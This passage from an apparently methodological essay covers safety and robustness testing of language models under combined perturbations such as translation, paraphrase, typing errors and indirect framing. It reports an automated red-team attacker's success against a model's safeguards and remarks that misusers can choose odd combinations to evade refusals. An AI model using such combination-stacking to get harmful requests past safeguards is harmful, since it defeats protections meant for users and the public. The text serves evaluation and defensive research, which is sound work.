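Developers already use freer kinds of search, which can cover combinations that no list of axes would include. The security company Gray Swan ran Shade, an automated attacker that draws on many strategies, including ones from real attacks, against Fable 5.1 with its safeguards on. According to Anthropic, Shade tried to get useful information on 100 harmful questions and 100 that could serve good or bad purposes. It succeeded on none of the harmful questions and two of the others. But a failed search may just mean that the attacker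 was weak, and a successful one doesn't show which part of the prompt was responsible unless someone removes the parts one by one.

The highest failure rate measured in a search tends to exceed that combination's true rate. If a team tested all 1,024 combinations with 100 requests each and the true failure rate was 10% for every combination, the highest measured rate would probably be 20% or more by chance alone. The team should therefore measure the worst combination again on new requests and report the second figure.

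### Stacks that no longer ask the same thing

Each additional change makes a request more likely to lose its original meaning. The estimate that 71% of requests would keep their intent through a paraphrase, a translation and an indirect framing (0.92 × 0.94 × 0.82) assumes that the losses are independent. The figure would be 68% if no two changes altered the meaning of the same request, and 82% if the losses overlapped as much as possible. It could be lower than 68%, because paraphrasing software may do worse on text that is already indirect. If each change kept the meaning 90% of the time and the losses were independent, the four-change stacks in the covering array would keep it only 66% of the time.

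In a safety test, a model looks safer when harmful requests lose their intent. Suppose a model answers 20% of harmful requests unsafely, whatever their form, but never answers unsafely when a request has lost its intent. With all three changes applied, its measured rate of unsafe answers is about 14%. A tester would report that stacking made the model 6 points safer, when the drop came entirely from requests that had lost their intent.

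The estimate of the interaction is less distorted. In this example, the measured rates for the three single changes would be 18.4%, 18.8% and 16.4%. Adding the three drops predicts 13.6% for the stack, close to the measured 14.2%. So if the losses are independent, comparing the stack with its parts is fairly reliable, but comparing it with the plain request isn't.

On questions with an answer key, perturbations that damage the meaning instead make the model look worse, as probably happened with some of the learner-English questions.

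People need to read a sample of texts with all the changes applied, because checking each change separately doesn't show whether the combination preserves meaning. Tran scored how well each family of changes preserved meaning, with 1.00 for layout changes and 0.74 for word-level changes such as typing errors and synonyms. But those scores come from only six texts, and they don't show what happens when a typing error occurs in a substituted synonym. Reading about 315 combined texts would be enough to estimate a rate near 71% to within 5 points.

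When raters reject the stacked version of a request, the tester should drop that request from every condition. Otherwise the stacked condition will contain a different and perhaps easier set of requests than the others. The remaining requests may still be unusual (short and blunt, for example), so the tester should also report how many were dropped and why.

Writers can also produce the combination directly, as native speakers did for the Korean study. A person writing an indirect Korean version of a request can keep its purpose in mind, whereas a chain of programs passes on every earlier mistake. Using writers costs more per text, and the result won't exactly match the sum of the separate changes, but it is probably closer to what a Korean user would write.

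### The case for changing one thing at a time

A covering array can test combinations with no more conditions than single changes need. Cost is the most common argument for single-axis tests, and going from 16 conditions to all 1,024 does multiply the bill by 64, but computing time is often cheap. In *Brittlebench*, one run of an open model on a benchmark took 5 to 15 minutes on a single graphics processor. At that rate, 106 conditions would take between 9 and 27 hours, and all 1,024 would take between 85 and 256. The whole study took an estimated 300 hours. Human checking is harder to reduce because people have to read every kind of combination, so it is a better reason than computing time to limit the number of combinations.

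The second argument is that single changes give a clear diagnosis. As Saltelli and colleagues put it, if only one input moves, any change in the output must come from that input. Developers need this because a result like "fails in Korean" suggests a remedy, unlike "fails in condition 203". But the diagnosis is valid only when the other inputs are at their defaults. In open models, for example, Korean wording had opposite effects on elaborate and plain prompts. Testing pairs as well as single changes keeps the diagnosis and shows whether it still holds when a second input changes.

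Saltelli and colleagues mention two other reasons why modellers prefer to vary one input at a time. The first is that a model is more likely to crash when many inputs change at once, though Saltelli and colleagues consider this a reason to change them together, because crashes expose errors. The second is that an honest analysis may show a range of outcomes too wide to please whoever commissioned it. A developer might be just as reluctant to publish the result for the worst combination in a factorial design.

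The strongest argument against testing combinations is that extreme ones are unrealistic. A real user is very unlikely to write in Hausa, in legal language, with seven typing errors in every ten words and the text in a code block. Failure on such an input is weak evidence of how a model performs in ordinary use, and training the model to handle it might be wasted effort. If most real inputs have at most one unusual feature, single-perturbation tests cover most of what matters.

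But some changes nearly always occur together. People who write in learner English also make typing errors, and Koreans tend to ask about Korean places. Testing these changes separately is less realistic than testing them together. A team with access to real conversations can count which combinations occur and test the common ones, even if this leaves most of the 1,024 combinations untested. Frequency matters less for misuse, because someone trying to get around a refusal can choose a combination that no ordinary user would write.

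Single perturbations should still be tested first. These tests show which types of perturbation have large effects, and they provide a predicted effect for each combination to compare with the measured one. A model that fails them needs fixing before anyone tests combinations. In the software studies, one or two conditions were enough to trigger most failures.

### What to say about untested combinations

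Failure rates measured separately for each perturbation don't by themselves limit the combined rate, so any estimate for an untested combination depends on an assumption. Usually the assumption is that the effects add, or that the combined effect equals the larger of the two. The report should state the assumption, the scale on which the effects are measured, and the evidence supporting the assumption for this model.

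A write-up of the tests should list the axes, the levels and the default, and say which combinations the team ran. "Tested in seven languages and under four framings" could mean 10 conditions, if the team changed only one axis at a time from the default, or 28, if it tested every language with every framing. The write-up should give the failure rate and the number of requests for every condition, because readers can't work out the separate rates from a pooled one. For stacked inputs, it should also give the order of the changes, the settings and random seeds of the programs that made them, and the share of inputs that human readers judged to have kept their original meaning.

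A report of no interaction should include the size of interaction the test could reliably detect. With 370 requests, failure rates near 10% and the same degree of pairing as in Zhou and colleagues' data, a test has an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of about 5.5 percentage points. If each condition uses different requests, the interaction must be 8.7 points for the same chance of detection. Smaller interactions could easily be missed. Similarly, if none of 300 stacked requests fail, the true failure rate for requests of that kind is probably below 1%, but this result can't be extended to a stack with one more change.

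A good statement might read: "We tested English, Korean and Hausa, each with and without typing errors, on the same 440 requests. We tested fictional framing in English only. We do not know how the model responds to fictional framing in Korean or Hausa, and readers should not use the English result as an estimate for either language."
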